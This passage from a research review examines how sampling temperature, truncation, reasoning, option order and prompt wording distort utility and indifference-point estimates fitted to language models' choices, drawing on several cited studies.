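These results fit the formula. In the games with the largest prize for Row, all three models' overall shares moved towards one half in both roles, and none crossed it. Gemma changed least, probably because its logit gaps were large. With a gap of 8, the probability of the less likely answer is 0.03 per cent at a temperature of 1 and only 0.5 per cent at 1.5. A strong bias towards one position persists for the same reason, and Gemma still chose the first option about 78 per cent of the time at 1.5.

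Raising the temperature also produces more unusable answers. Suppose the logits of "A" and "B" are both 20 and those of 100,000 other tokens are zero. The other tokens have a combined probability of 0.01 per cent at a temperature of 1, 7.5 per cent at 1.5 and 69 per cent at 2. In Foster's game, 99.6 per cent of Qwen's replies were valid at a temperature of 1, but only 85.4 per cent at 1.5. He dropped any temperature at which fewer than 95 per cent were valid. Discarding invalid replies doesn't bias a one-token measurement, because the other tokens reduce the probabilities of "A" and "B" by the same factor.

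### Top-p truncation

Many programs also apply top-p truncation. They keep the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, p, then discard the rest and rescale the remaining probabilities. This can change the ratio between "A" and "B" by removing one of them.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the $40 chooser's temperature is 1. At $44 the sure sum has a probability of 69 per cent, below the threshold, so the program keeps both answers. At $45 the probability is 73 per cent, so the program keeps only the sure sum and the model takes it every time. At $35 the model never takes the sure sum. A researcher who samples at $35 and $45 would conclude that the chooser is perfectly consistent, although without truncation it would choose the less likely option in 27 per cent of samples at either price. A threshold of 0.9 has the same effect at about $29 and $51.

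With only two possible tokens, truncation treats both the same way, so the indifference point remains at $40. But the log-odds are no longer inversely proportional to temperature. If the program applies the temperature first, raising it from 1 to 2 at $45 reduces the sure sum's probability to 62 per cent, and truncation no longer removes the other answer. The sure sum's observed share then falls from 100 to 62 per cent, whereas without truncation it would fall from 73 to 62. Truncation can also remove one of three options. If their probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent and the threshold is 0.8, the third option never appears, even if it is "equal preference".

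Sun and Zhang's proof that token probabilities match average choices requires sampling in proportion to the full distribution. Foster ran the open models on his own hardware, where he could turn truncation off. The providers of the three closed models in his study do not disclose all the sampling settings, so a share of 100 per cent from one of those models may partly reflect truncation.

### When the model reasons first

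When a model reasons before it answers, the program applies the temperature to every token of the reasoning. The probability of taking the sure sum is the combined probability of all the chains of reasoning that end in that choice. Temperature can therefore change which option the model is more likely to choose, even though it doesn't change the ranking of tokens at any given step.

Suppose a model's reasoning about the $40 offer begins in one of three ways, and the opening determines the answer. An opening that calculates the gamble's average payoff leads to the gamble, while one about losing money or one about regret leads to the sure sum. At a temperature of 1, the calculation has a probability of 50 per cent and the other two openings have 25 per cent each, so the model is indifferent at $40. The calculation's probability rises to 67 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 41 per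 cent at 2. It is still the most common opening at 2, but a higher temperature gives more weight to the less common openings, which both lead to the sure sum.

The indifference point moves as a result. If each extra dollar lowers the calculation's logit by 0.2 relative to the other two, the model is indifferent at about $41.70 at a temperature of 0.5, $40 at 1 and $36.50 at 2. Truncation can move it too. With a threshold of 0.7, the program keeps the calculation and only one of the other openings, so at $40 and a temperature of 1 the model takes the gamble two thirds of the time. The indifference point can also move with one-token answers if the researcher counts several tokens as one answer, such as "A" with and without a space before it.

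Foster also compared immediate and reasoned answers at a temperature of 1. The table covers the games in which Row's top prize was four times the base prize, and each figure is based on 1,440 replies.

| Model | Row chooses Top, immediate | Row chooses Top, reasoned | Column chooses Left, immediate | Column chooses Left, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 65.2% | 99.4% | 56.3% | 2.3% |
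| Gemma 4 (31B) | 55.8% | 99.8% | 32.5% | 16.2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 54.2% | 97.2% | 55.1% | 47.4% |

Qwen's choices changed most strikingly when it played as Column. In one version with a base prize of $100, where Left had the letter F and came first, Qwen chose Left in 75 per cent of immediate replies and 5 per cent of reasoned ones. A utility estimated from its immediate answers would therefore predict its reasoned answers badly. Changing the temperature could not cause such a reversal in a one-token answer, because if Left has a majority at one temperature, it has a majority at all of them. Foster tested reasoned answers at only one positive temperature, so the comparison doesn't show whether temperature itself would change them. The two prompts also differed, since one asked for only a letter and the other asked for step-by-step thinking.

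Temperature can do little to change some reasoned choices. When Row's top prize was four or eight times the base prize, Gemma chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 prompts. If nearly every chain of reasoning leads to the same answer, changing how often each chain occurs has little effect.

Temperature is more likely to affect Gemma's choices as Column. Foster read five of its replies that chose Left and five that chose Right, all with a base prize of $100. In the Left replies, Gemma reasoned that it would earn $100 either way because Row would respond to its choice, and picked Left because the players' combined earnings would be higher. In the Right replies, it reasoned that Row would choose Top for the large prize, which makes Right the better choice. A different temperature could change how often each argument occurs, and therefore the share of replies that choose Left.

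A neutral model may also fail to produce an even split. In a separate task without prizes or an opponent, Foster told models to choose a named letter with a stated probability. When that probability was one half, Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron chose the named letter in 66.5, 75.2 and 81.0 per cent of immediate replies. When the probabilities were unequal, Qwen chose the less likely letter in 14.7 per cent of immediate replies at a temperature of 1, close to the 17.3 per cent that the instructions implied overall. When it reasoned first, it chose the less likely letter in none of 3,840 replies. In its reasoning, it tended to settle on one letter instead of randomising.

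Discarding invalid replies is also riskier when the model reasons. Foster first limited Qwen's replies to 16,384 tokens, which cut off 285 of 3,024, nearly all in the games with the larger prizes. If longer reasoning tends to favour one answer, discarding the cut-off replies biases the result. After Foster doubled the limit, only 7 of 8,648 game replies were cut off.

### Comparing fitted utilities across temperatures

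Mazeika and colleagues checked whether temperature affected the utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For both models, the mean utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. The number of samples per prompt had a larger effect on GPT-4o's utilities. Since their prompts asked for only "A" or "B", the one-token formula predicts the stable ordering they found.

The formula also predicts that utilities measured against a fixed level of noise spread out as the temperature falls, and a correlation can't detect this. If the kayak, the horse and the apartment have utilities of 0, 1 and 3 at one temperature and 0, 2 and 6 at another, the correlation between the two sets is 1. Regressing the second set on the first would reveal the difference, because the slope would be 2. Comparing the size of utility gaps between studies therefore requires knowing each study's temperature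 and how it set the unit.

Individual utilities can also change between temperatures even when the correlation is 0.99. If the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 at one temperature, adding independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.14 would still give a correlation of 0.99. The difference between two utilities would then typically change by 0.2, enough to considerably distort an exchange rate between lives. The correlations are good evidence for the overall ranking, but the exchange rates need a separate check.

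In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) used three games to estimate how many steps ahead models reason about other players. They mostly used a temperature of 0.5, and found that temperatures of 0.25 and 0.75 made little difference. But this is a narrow range, and an indifference point could move by several dollars without changing how many steps ahead a model reasons.

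### Sensitivity to expected utility in GPT-4o and Claude

Helzner tested whether a higher temperature makes a language model's choices follow expected utility less closely. He measured this with a sensitivity parameter, which multiplies the difference in expected utility between two options to give the log-odds of choosing one over the other. At a sensitivity of zero the model chooses at random, and at higher values it more reliably picks the option with the highest expected utility.

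In the first task, a model assessed 30 insurance claims in writing. It then read its own assessments of two to four claims at a time and chose one to forward for investigation. It made 300 choices at each of five temperatures, facing about 100 such problems in three different orders. *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (Helzner, 2026) describes a problem with four claims, which concerned a sports injury, water damage, hail damage and a $60,000 theft with no forced entry and no working cameras. At temperature 0, GPT-4o chose the theft in all three orders. The second task replaced the claims with gambles that paid from $0 to $3, some with ambiguous odds.

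Helzner inferred the beliefs and utilities from the choices and from numerical summaries of the written assessments, then estimated how sensitivity changed with temperature. The intervals below contain the slope with 90 per cent probability, given the model and the data.

| Model and task | Change in sensitivity per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
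| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, gambles | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gambles | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

Sensitivity clearly fell with temperature in GPT-4o. Helzner found no clear decline in Claude, but his study could easily have missed one. On the insurance task, it could reliably detect a decline only if the slope was about 36 or steeper, enough to roughly halve Claude's sensitivity between temperatures of 0 and 1. A decline as steep as GPT-4o's would have been too small to detect. The probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper than Claude's on this task was 0.82, so the results don't establish a difference between the models.

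The estimates are more informative about the one-token formula. If temperature only divided a fixed logit gap, and the fitted utilities were correct, sensitivity would be inversely proportional to temperature. On the gambles, GPT-4o's sensitivity should then have fallen by four fifths between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.5, but the median estimate fell by about half, from 106.9 to 52.2. Claude's sensitivity should have fallen by the same proportion between 0.2 and 1, but its estimate rose from 56.1 to 66.4. Even if Claude's sensitivity at 0.2 were at the top of its interval, a fall of four fifths would bring it to about 17, well below the interval of 45.3 to 99.8 at a temperature of 1.

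A likely reason is that the sensitivity parameter also absorbs errors in the fitted utilities. If the fit ranks two claims the wrong way round, a model that always picks the same claim appears to make a mistake every time. Apparent mistakes also occur if the order of the claims affects the choice. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove these apparent mistakes. At temperature 0, where the formula implies unlimited sensitivity, the sensitivity estimates for the gambles were 110.4 for GPT-4o and 85.4 for Claude. A low sensitivity estimate can therefore mean either that the model's answers are noisy or that the fitted utilities are wrong.

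Temperature also affected the written assessments, because the models wrote new ones at each setting. At high temperatures, GPT-4o may have chosen less consistently, written less useful assessments, or both. Helzner acknowledges that the design can't distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could do so by having the model write the assessments once, at a fixed temperature, and varying the temperature only for the final choice.

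### Temperature zero and missing settings

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but the answers can still vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may change the order of additions depending on how many other requests it is processing, which slightly changes the logits.

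For a one-token answer, such a tiny change matters only when the two logits are almost equal, so repeated answers will vary only very near the indifference point. It can matter much more in a long chain of reasoning, where it can change a word at any near-tie and so alter everything after it. Some of the models that chose between films were slightly inconsistent on repeated questions even at temperature 0, so researchers should test repeatability at this setting too.

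Some providers restrict the temperature or don't let researchers set it. When Helzner ran his experiments, OpenAI accepted values from 0 to 2 but Anthropic only from 0 to 1, so he could not test both models over the same range. Foster set the temperature to 1 for GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but had to use the default for Claude Haiku 5.5 because its interface doesn't accept a temperature. Researchers can still find such a model's indifference point by varying the offer, but the estimated spread applies only to the default setting. If the model reasons before answering, they also can't test whether its indifference point would move at another temperature.

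## The order, labels and number of options

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place or label. Suppose the $40 chooser gives a bonus of one logit to whichever option comes first. Each extra dollar adds 0.2 to the log-odds of taking the sure sum, so the bonus is worth $5. The chooser is then indifferent at $35 when the sure sum comes first and at $45 when the gamble comes first.

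### The mirrored prompt

The usual remedy is to ask every question twice, the second time with the options swapped. Buchanan and Foster take the log-odds of A over B in each version, subtract the swapped value from the original and halve the result. At $50, with the sure sum as option A, the chooser's log-odds are 2 from the content plus 1 from the bonus, or 3. In the swapped prompt the gamble is option A, so the log-odds are −2 + 1, or −1. Half the difference between 3 and −1 is 2, the log-odds without the bias. Half their sum is 1, the bonus, so the two prompts also measure the bias.

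Averaging the choice shares instead of the log-odds still puts the indifference point at $40, but it flattens the curve. At $50 the chooser takes the sure sum in 95 per cent of samples when it comes first and 73 per cent when it comes second. The average is 84 per cent, while an unbiased chooser would take it in 88 per cent. The average is lower because the curve levels off towards 100 per cent, so the bonus for coming first raises one share by 7 points and lowers the other by 15.

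| Sure sum | No bias | Bonus of 1, shares averaged | Bonus of 4, shares averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $45 | 73% | 69% | 52% |
| $50 | 88% | 84% | 56% |
| $60 | 98% | 97% | 75% |

With a position bonus of 4, a chooser with clear preferences looks almost indifferent at every price from $30 to $50 when its choices are averaged over both orders. Mazeika and colleagues averaged their samples this way, so their fitted utility gaps are probably too small wherever a model's position bias was strong.

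Averaging log-odds requires access to the logits, or choice shares that are not 0 or 100 per cent. Researchers who have only sampled answers usually add a constant to the fitted curve to represent the average bonus for the first option. This works if the bonus is the same for every pair of options, but if it varies, the variation acts as noise and makes the fitted curve too flat.

When the logits are available, the mirrored correction removes a bonus that varies from pair to pair, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair. It fails if the bonus depends on which option comes first. Suppose a chooser values the gamble at $40, and the first option gets a bonus of 1 when it is the sure sum but 3 when it is the gamble. The chooser is indifferent at $35 when the sure sum comes first and at $55 when the gamble does, so the correction gives $45 instead of $40. A chooser who values the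 gamble at $45 and has a bonus of 2 in both orders would give the same answers, so answers from both orders are not enough to distinguish the two choosers.

Swapping the options also swaps their letters, because option A always comes first. The correction removes both a bias towards the letter A and a bias towards the first position, but it can't measure them separately. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that position matters more than the letter. A direct test would list option B above option A in half the prompts.

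### How much first place is worth

To measure position bias directly, Buchanan and Foster offered models the same portfolio as both A and B, for each of their 170 portfolios. Their symmetry score is twice the share of the less common answer, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always gives the same letter. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. The other three were Llama 3.1 (8B) at 0.836, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42, Gemma 2 at 0.797 and Llama 3.1 (70B) at 0.269. The bias is harmless in these questions because the client gets the same portfolio either way.

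These scores are a poor guide to how much position bias distorts a utility estimate, because they also depend on how strongly the model's logits respond to the portfolios. Dividing the logit bonus for first place by the scale parameter, κ, converts it into utility. For Qwen 3 (14B), the bonus averages 1.38 logits and κ is 0.632, so first place is worth about 2.2 percentage points of return, holding the second moment fixed. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the bonus is only 0.17 logits, but κ is 0.039, so first place is worth about 4.5 points. The table shows the converted bonus for all seven open models, with negative values for models that favour the second option.

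| Model | Symmetry score | Bonus in logits, selected pairs | Bonus in points of return, selected pairs | Bonus in points of return, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.72 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | −0.57 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 0.59 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.38 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
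| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.30 | 1.0 | −2.1 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 1.38 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best symmetry score and the largest bias in points of return on the selected pairs, while Gemma 4 has the worst score and the smallest bias. The earlier choice between a cautious portfolio (8 per cent return, 15 per cent standard deviation) and a bold one (14 and 30 per cent) illustrates the difference between the two measures. According to the fitted formula, Llama takes the bold portfolio in 53 per cent of samples when that portfolio is listed first and 44 per cent when it is listed second, so the order determines which portfolio Llama favours. Qwen 3 (14B) favours the bold portfolio in both orders, although its probability of choosing it moves much further, from 97 per cent when it is listed first to 67 per cent when it is listed second.

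The bias also depends on which portfolios the researcher compares. Qwen 3 (8B) favoured the first option in the selected pairs and the second option in the random ones. Buchanan and Foster drew ten random sets, and in each the average bonus was between −1.06 and −0.92 logits, so an unlucky draw can't explain the reversal. A single constant therefore describes this model's bias poorly.

### Close choices

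Buchanan and Foster also counted how often an open model favoured the same position in both orders, meaning that position decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons where the higher return came with more risk. When the two portfolios had roughly equal utility for the model, the figure was 42 per cent, ranging from 27 per cent for Gemma 2 to 59 per cent for Llama 3.1 (70B).

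A client loses little if her agent picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal portfolios, but close choices like this are the most informative ones for measuring an indifference point. At temperature 0, the $40 chooser with a bonus of 1 takes whichever option comes first whenever the sure sum is between $35 and $45. A bisection search that always puts the sure sum first will settle near $35, and one that randomizes the order for each question can settle anywhere in that range.

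Reasoning before answering did not remove the bias in the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested. The bonus for first place grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logits for Llama 3.1 (8B), from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 (8B) it reversed, from 0.30 to −1.14. The models' scale parameters also rose, but first place still ended up worth 14.4 points of return for Llama, almost the full range of returns in the experiment. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a model's written reasoning may rationalise the bias instead of correcting it.

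### Cycles and third options

Position bias can create cycles among options that a model values equally. If a researcher offers a kayak or a horse, then a horse or an apartment, then an apartment or a kayak, a model that always picks the first option will choose the kayak over the horse, the horse over the apartment, and the apartment over the kayak. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested transitivity after correcting for order. Random answers would score about 0.5. The models' scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 (70B), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Haiku's cycles could partly be sampling noise in near-ties, but the other Anthropic and OpenAI models answered each question the same number of times as Haiku and produced no cycles.

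Adding a third option caused more trouble. Within a single prompt, the softmax rule makes the ratio between the probabilities of A and B independent of C's logit. But adding C changes the prompt, which can change the logits of A and B. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two, so there was no reason for the preference between those two to change. Their score is 1 if the log-odds between the original two stay the same, and it approaches 0 as they change more. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B).

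These scores have the same problem as the symmetry scores. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 2.7 in log-odds, and a score of 0.920 to a change of about 0.16. Dividing these changes by κ gives roughly 1.8 points of return for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama, so the third portfolio distorts Llama's utilities more. The conversion is approximate because each score is an average over many pairs.

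Buchanan and Foster conclude that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to a third option are closely related, because models with low symmetry scores also had low third-option scores. The evidence for this is weak, since the correlation between the two scores across their twelve models is about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 for symmetry but 0.802 with a third option, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327. A high κ also lowers both scores, so they could be correlated even if the two sensitivities had different causes.

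They also conclude that the ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of preference is not. This instability is a bigger problem for a cardinal scale than for a ranking. If an irrelevant third portfolio can halve the log-odds between two others, the size of the utility gap between them depends on what else was in the prompt.

### What fine-tuning changed

When Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen level of risk aversion, they also trained them to ignore how the options were presented. They penalised any preference between identical portfolios and any mismatch between a model's choices when a pair was shown in both orders. They also added a clearly worse third portfolio to pairs, showed the three in all six orders, and penalised changes in the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

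The symmetry score rose from 0.836 to 0.994 for the nearly risk-neutral copy and to 0.987 for the more risk-averse one. The third-option score rose from 0.920 to 0.948 for the nearly risk-neutral copy but fell to 0.800 for the more risk-averse one. That fall is misleading because training also increased κ from 0.039 to 0.719. Measured in points of return, the third portfolio's effect shrank for both copies, from about 4.2 to 0.6 for the more risk-averse copy and to 0.1 for the nearly risk-neutral one.

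The extra penalties mattered. Earlier copies, which Buchanan and Foster trained mainly to match the utility formula, had third-option scores of 0.587 and 0.355. So training can greatly reduce these failures, at least for one small model and the kind of question it was trained on. But it doesn't help researchers measure an existing model's preferences, because it may change the preferences as well as the bias.

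### Models that always take the first option

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to book hotels in New York. Each of 3,600 tasks listed two or three real hotels with their prices, star ratings, review scores and other details. Prices ranged from $45 to $1,650 a night. The models answered every task twice at temperature 0, with the hotels in a different order each time.

Five models picked the earlier hotel so often that Kireyev classified them as position-locked: Llama 3.2 (1B) at 100 per cent, Mistral (7B) at 99.5, Qwen 3 (0.6B) at 98.5, and Llama 3 (8B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) at 88.2 each. The next highest was Mistral-Nemo (12B) at 80.7 per cent. Several other Qwen 3 models picked the earlier hotel only about 20 per cent of the time. Kireyev regards position-locking as a failure that prevents researchers from estimating preferences, not as a preference for the earlier hotel. He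 also points out that any website that orders the list controls what such a model books.

Llama 3.1 (8B) showed almost no position bias when choosing between identical portfolios, but it consistently chose the first of two hotels. The temperature of 0 partly explains this, because at that setting any position bonus larger than the utility gap decides the choice every time. But the model still picked the first hotel in 89.2 per cent of two-hotel answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the bonus was probably larger for hotels. Researchers can't assume that position bias measured on one task is the same on another.

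A locked model's answers are weak evidence of its preferences, but its logits may still reveal them. For example, if the first option gets a bonus of 4 logits and the utility gap is 3 logits, a model at temperature 0 picks the first option in both orders, although it clearly prefers one of the options. All five locked models have open weights, so a researcher could read their logits and apply the mirrored correction. Buchanan and Foster did this for Qwen 3 (14B), which almost always picks A when the portfolios are identical, and obtained a precise estimate of its risk aversion.

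Kireyev's test with five hotels also suggests that Llama 3.1 (8B) responds to more than an option's position. It picked the first hotel 61.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the utilities Kireyev had fitted to its choices between two hotels predicted 42.3 per cent of its choices among five, about twice as many as guessing would.

For three models without a strong preference for first place, such predictions were right 44 to 52 per cent of the time. The strength of their preferences changed more. Gemma 2 (9B)'s weight on the logarithm of price fell from 5.71 with two hotels to 3.49 with five, while Qwen 3 (4B)'s rose from 1.59 to 2.61. This fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that adding an option changes the strength of a model's preferences more than their ranking.

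### Indifference or no preference?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as a sign of indifference in forced choices. A person who doesn't care which of two options she gets, but has to pick one, may always pick the first. Averaging over both orders then gives an even split, which a random utility model correctly represents as indifference.

Critics reply that someone who finds the question absurd, or has never thought about it, might also tick the first box. An even split would then show only that the researcher had failed to measure a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a similar concern about surveys used to find out which culture's values a model shares. Researchers assume that the results reflect the model rather than the design of the test, often without checking. Khan and colleagues tested this assumption and two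 others, and concluded that the survey approach has significant limitations.

A large bonus can also hide a real preference, as it does for the $40 chooser in the first table. These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the options:

| Test | Indifference, with order breaking ties | A preference plus a constant bonus | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve one option slightly | The model takes the improved option in both orders | Order decides until the improvement outweighs the bonus | Order still decides |
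| Make the options very unequal | The effect of order on the log-odds disappears | Order shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but the better option wins | Order still decides |
| Compare each option with other outcomes | Both do equally well | The preferred option does better | Order decides these choices too |

The first test also distinguishes indifference from being unable to compare two options. A person torn between two careers is usually still torn after one of them offers an extra $100 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, she would now choose the one with the extra $100. A model could be unable to compare some pairs of outcomes, which would violate completeness, and still rank others clearly.

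The third test needs care because, if a model picks the first option in both orders, averaging the shares pushes the fitted utilities of those two outcomes together. Their closeness is then hardly independent evidence of indifference. The researcher should leave the pair out and estimate both utilities from comparisons with other outcomes. If they are still close, the case for indifference is much stronger.

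The existing evidence is mixed on whether position acts as a tie-breaking rule or a constant bonus. In Buchanan and Foster's study, position decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was clearly better, so the models did have preferences between portfolios, but both explanations predict this. The results for identical portfolios favour a tie-breaking rule in some models. The symmetry score of Qwen 3 (14B) implies an average gap of at least 7.7 logits between two identical portfolios, more than five times its average bonus in the selected pairs. If Gemma 2's bias is similar for every portfolio, its score corresponds to a gap of only about 0.4 logits, which is less than its average bonus of 0.7. Choosing between identical portfolios is also an unusual task, and models may handle it differently from ordinary near-ties.

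Indifference is a less plausible explanation for the locked models in Kireyev's study. When Llama 3.1 (8B) chose between two hotels, it picked the first one about 93 per cent of the time, so it can have chosen the same hotel in both orders for at most about 13 per cent of pairs. The hotels differed greatly in price and quality, so it would be strange for the model to be indifferent between almost all pairs. More likely, the content of the options had too little effect on the answer. The interpretation of an order effect depends on the model and the task, so researchers have to test it each time.

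### Letting a model answer "equal"

Letting the model report indifference is a more direct way to look for it. *Mind the Gap* asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. Depending on the model, 48.2 to 100 per cent of the answers were "equal preference" or "depends", so even the most decisive model picked one of the two values only about half the time. Qwen 3 (8B) mostly answered "depends".

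Counting all these answers as indifference would be a mistake. "Equal preference" does express indifference, but "depends" may mean that the question lacks the details needed to answer it. Someone with firm values could reasonably want to know whose privacy was at stake and what the lie was. Offering neutral answers also adds options to the prompt, which can change how a model chooses between the original two.

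The researchers compared the models' rankings of 16 values, based on abstract questions, with rankings based on their choices in 3,000 dilemmas, in which each action served different values. They excluded neutral answers from the rankings. When the dilemmas required a choice, allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions brought the two rankings closer together. For Llama 3.1 (405B), the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that the models had no clear preference in many of the abstract comparisons where they had been forced to choose.

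When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained to rank the values reliably. But the forced choices in the dilemmas matched the models' clearest stated priorities well, which suggests that those choices were not just noise.

These comparisons are between whole rankings, so they can't show whether neutral answers occur on the same pairs as order effects. A researcher could find out by asking about each pair in both orders with a forced choice, then again with "equal" allowed. If order effects reflect indifference, "equal" answers should be concentrated on pairs where the model's forced choice changed with the order. If "equal" answers are just as common on pairs where the model chose the same option in both orders, they probably reflect caution or uncertainty.

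The same test works for an indifference point. At temperature 0, the $40 chooser with a bonus of 1 takes the first option at every price from $35 to $45. Suppose the prompt now allows it to answer "equal". If it does so throughout that range, it was probably using order to break ties, and a range describes its valuation better than a single price. If it answers "equal" only from $39 to $41 and otherwise picks the better option in both orders, it had a preference that it could report but that the forced choice didn't show.

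## The wording of the prompt

Researchers can change the wording of a question in three ways, each with different implications for a utility estimate. A paraphrase leaves the decision unchanged, as when "select" replaces "choose". A frame keeps the payoffs but changes what the decision seems to be about, as when a prompt presents dividing a sum of money as a currency trade. A persona or instruction changes whose preferences the model should act on, as when a prompt adds that the client is a student with little money.

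Paraphrases and frames test whether a model's choices stay the same when the wording changes but the payoffs don't. If a model's estimated risk aversion depends on the choice of verb, the estimate reflects the prompt as much as the model. Frames are a less clear test, because a chooser may reasonably care about more than the payoffs. Personas don't test invariance, because a good assistant should choose differently for a student and a banker.

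### Three wordings of the same portfolios

To test paraphrases, Buchanan and Foster gave their seven open models the same pairs of portfolios in three wordings. The original prompt describes each portfolio in a sentence that begins "Option A offers an expected return of". The compact version lists the same numbers in the form "expected return = 12%; standard deviation = 20%". The neutral version also uses full sentences, but in it the model is "comparing" portfolios and has to "select" one. The table gives the estimates of risk aversion, β, with their average and standard deviation across the three wordings.

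| Model | Original | Compact | Neutral | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0065 | 0.0014 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 0.0046 | 0.0003 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 0.0044 | 0.0010 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0067 | 0.0040 |
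| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 0.0031 | 0.0009 |

Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 8 per cent and its standard deviation rises from 20 to 30 per cent. According to the fitted formula, Gemma 4 would accept the added risk only for at least 2.4 percentage points of extra return with the original wording, 2.4 with the compact one and 2.7 with the neutral one. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the figures are 5.7, 0.1 and 3.2 points. Changing the prompt would therefore barely affect a client who used Gemma, but a client who used Llama could get either cautious advice or advice that almost ignores risk.

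The wording also changes which portfolio some models prefer. In the earlier choice between a cautious and a bold portfolio, a model with a β of about 0.0074 is indifferent. Llama 3.1 (8B), Ministral and Gemma 2 prefer the cautious portfolio under the original wording and the bold one under the other two wordings.

Llama's original estimate comes from only 200 pairs of portfolios, because the others failed the checks for valid answers. This probably doesn't explain the drop to 0.0002, since 680 random pairs in the original wording gave a β of 0.0096. Both models took much less account of risk when the compact version of the prompt gave the numbers as a list. Llama's fitted weight on return fell by about half, but its weight on the second moment fell by 99 per cent. Ministral's weight on return rose slightly, while its weight on the second moment fell by more than half.

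Every model still favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk in all three wordings. A model that chose by return alone would also pass this test, so the test can't detect the change in Llama. The evidence that all the models are risk averse is also weaker in the compact wording, where Llama's β is only between one and three standard errors above zero.

### Reporting the spread between wordings

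The standard error of Llama's β reflects only the scatter around the fitted formula. All the pairs share one prompt, so any effect the wording has on all of them changes the formula itself and doesn't add to the scatter. In the original wording the standard error is 0.0004, and a 95 per cent interval based on it would put the extra return that Llama requires at about 5 to 6.4 points. The results of both other wordings fall far outside that interval. Asking about more pairs in the original wording would shrink the standard error further but wouldn't show that another wording gives a different answer.

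A researcher can report both kinds of uncertainty by giving the standard error within each wording and the standard deviation between wordings. An interval around the average over wordings should count each wording as one observation, so the standard error of the average is the standard deviation between wordings divided by the square root of the number of wordings. With only three wordings, a 95 per cent interval extends 4.3 of these standard errors either way, which gives 0.0038 to 0.0054 for Gemma 4 and −0.0062 to 0.0163 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Llama's interval includes zero, so the three estimates together don't establish that it is averse to risk. These intervals also assume that the wordings are a random sample of the ways to ask the question. They aren't, because all three prompts came from the same two researchers.

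The same reasoning applies when researchers count sampled answers. Suppose the $40 chooser's indifference point varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation of $4. If a researcher collects 1,000 answers to one paraphrase, half at $35 and half at $45, the standard error for that wording is about 36 cents, but the estimate typically misses the average over paraphrases by about $4. Splitting the same answers among ten paraphrases reduces the typical error to about $1.30.

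Comparisons between models need this correction as well. Llama 3.1 (8B) is the second most cautious of the seven models in the original wording, the least cautious in the compact wording and the most cautious in the neutral one. If all seven had the same underlying β and varied only with the wording, as much as they do in the table, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.0014, which is also the actual figure. A ranking of all seven from one prompt is therefore not reliable. Without Llama 3.1 (8B) and Ministral, the expected figure is 0.0005 and the actual one is 0.0013, so the other five models probably differ in their attitudes to risk.

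### A dictator game in disguise

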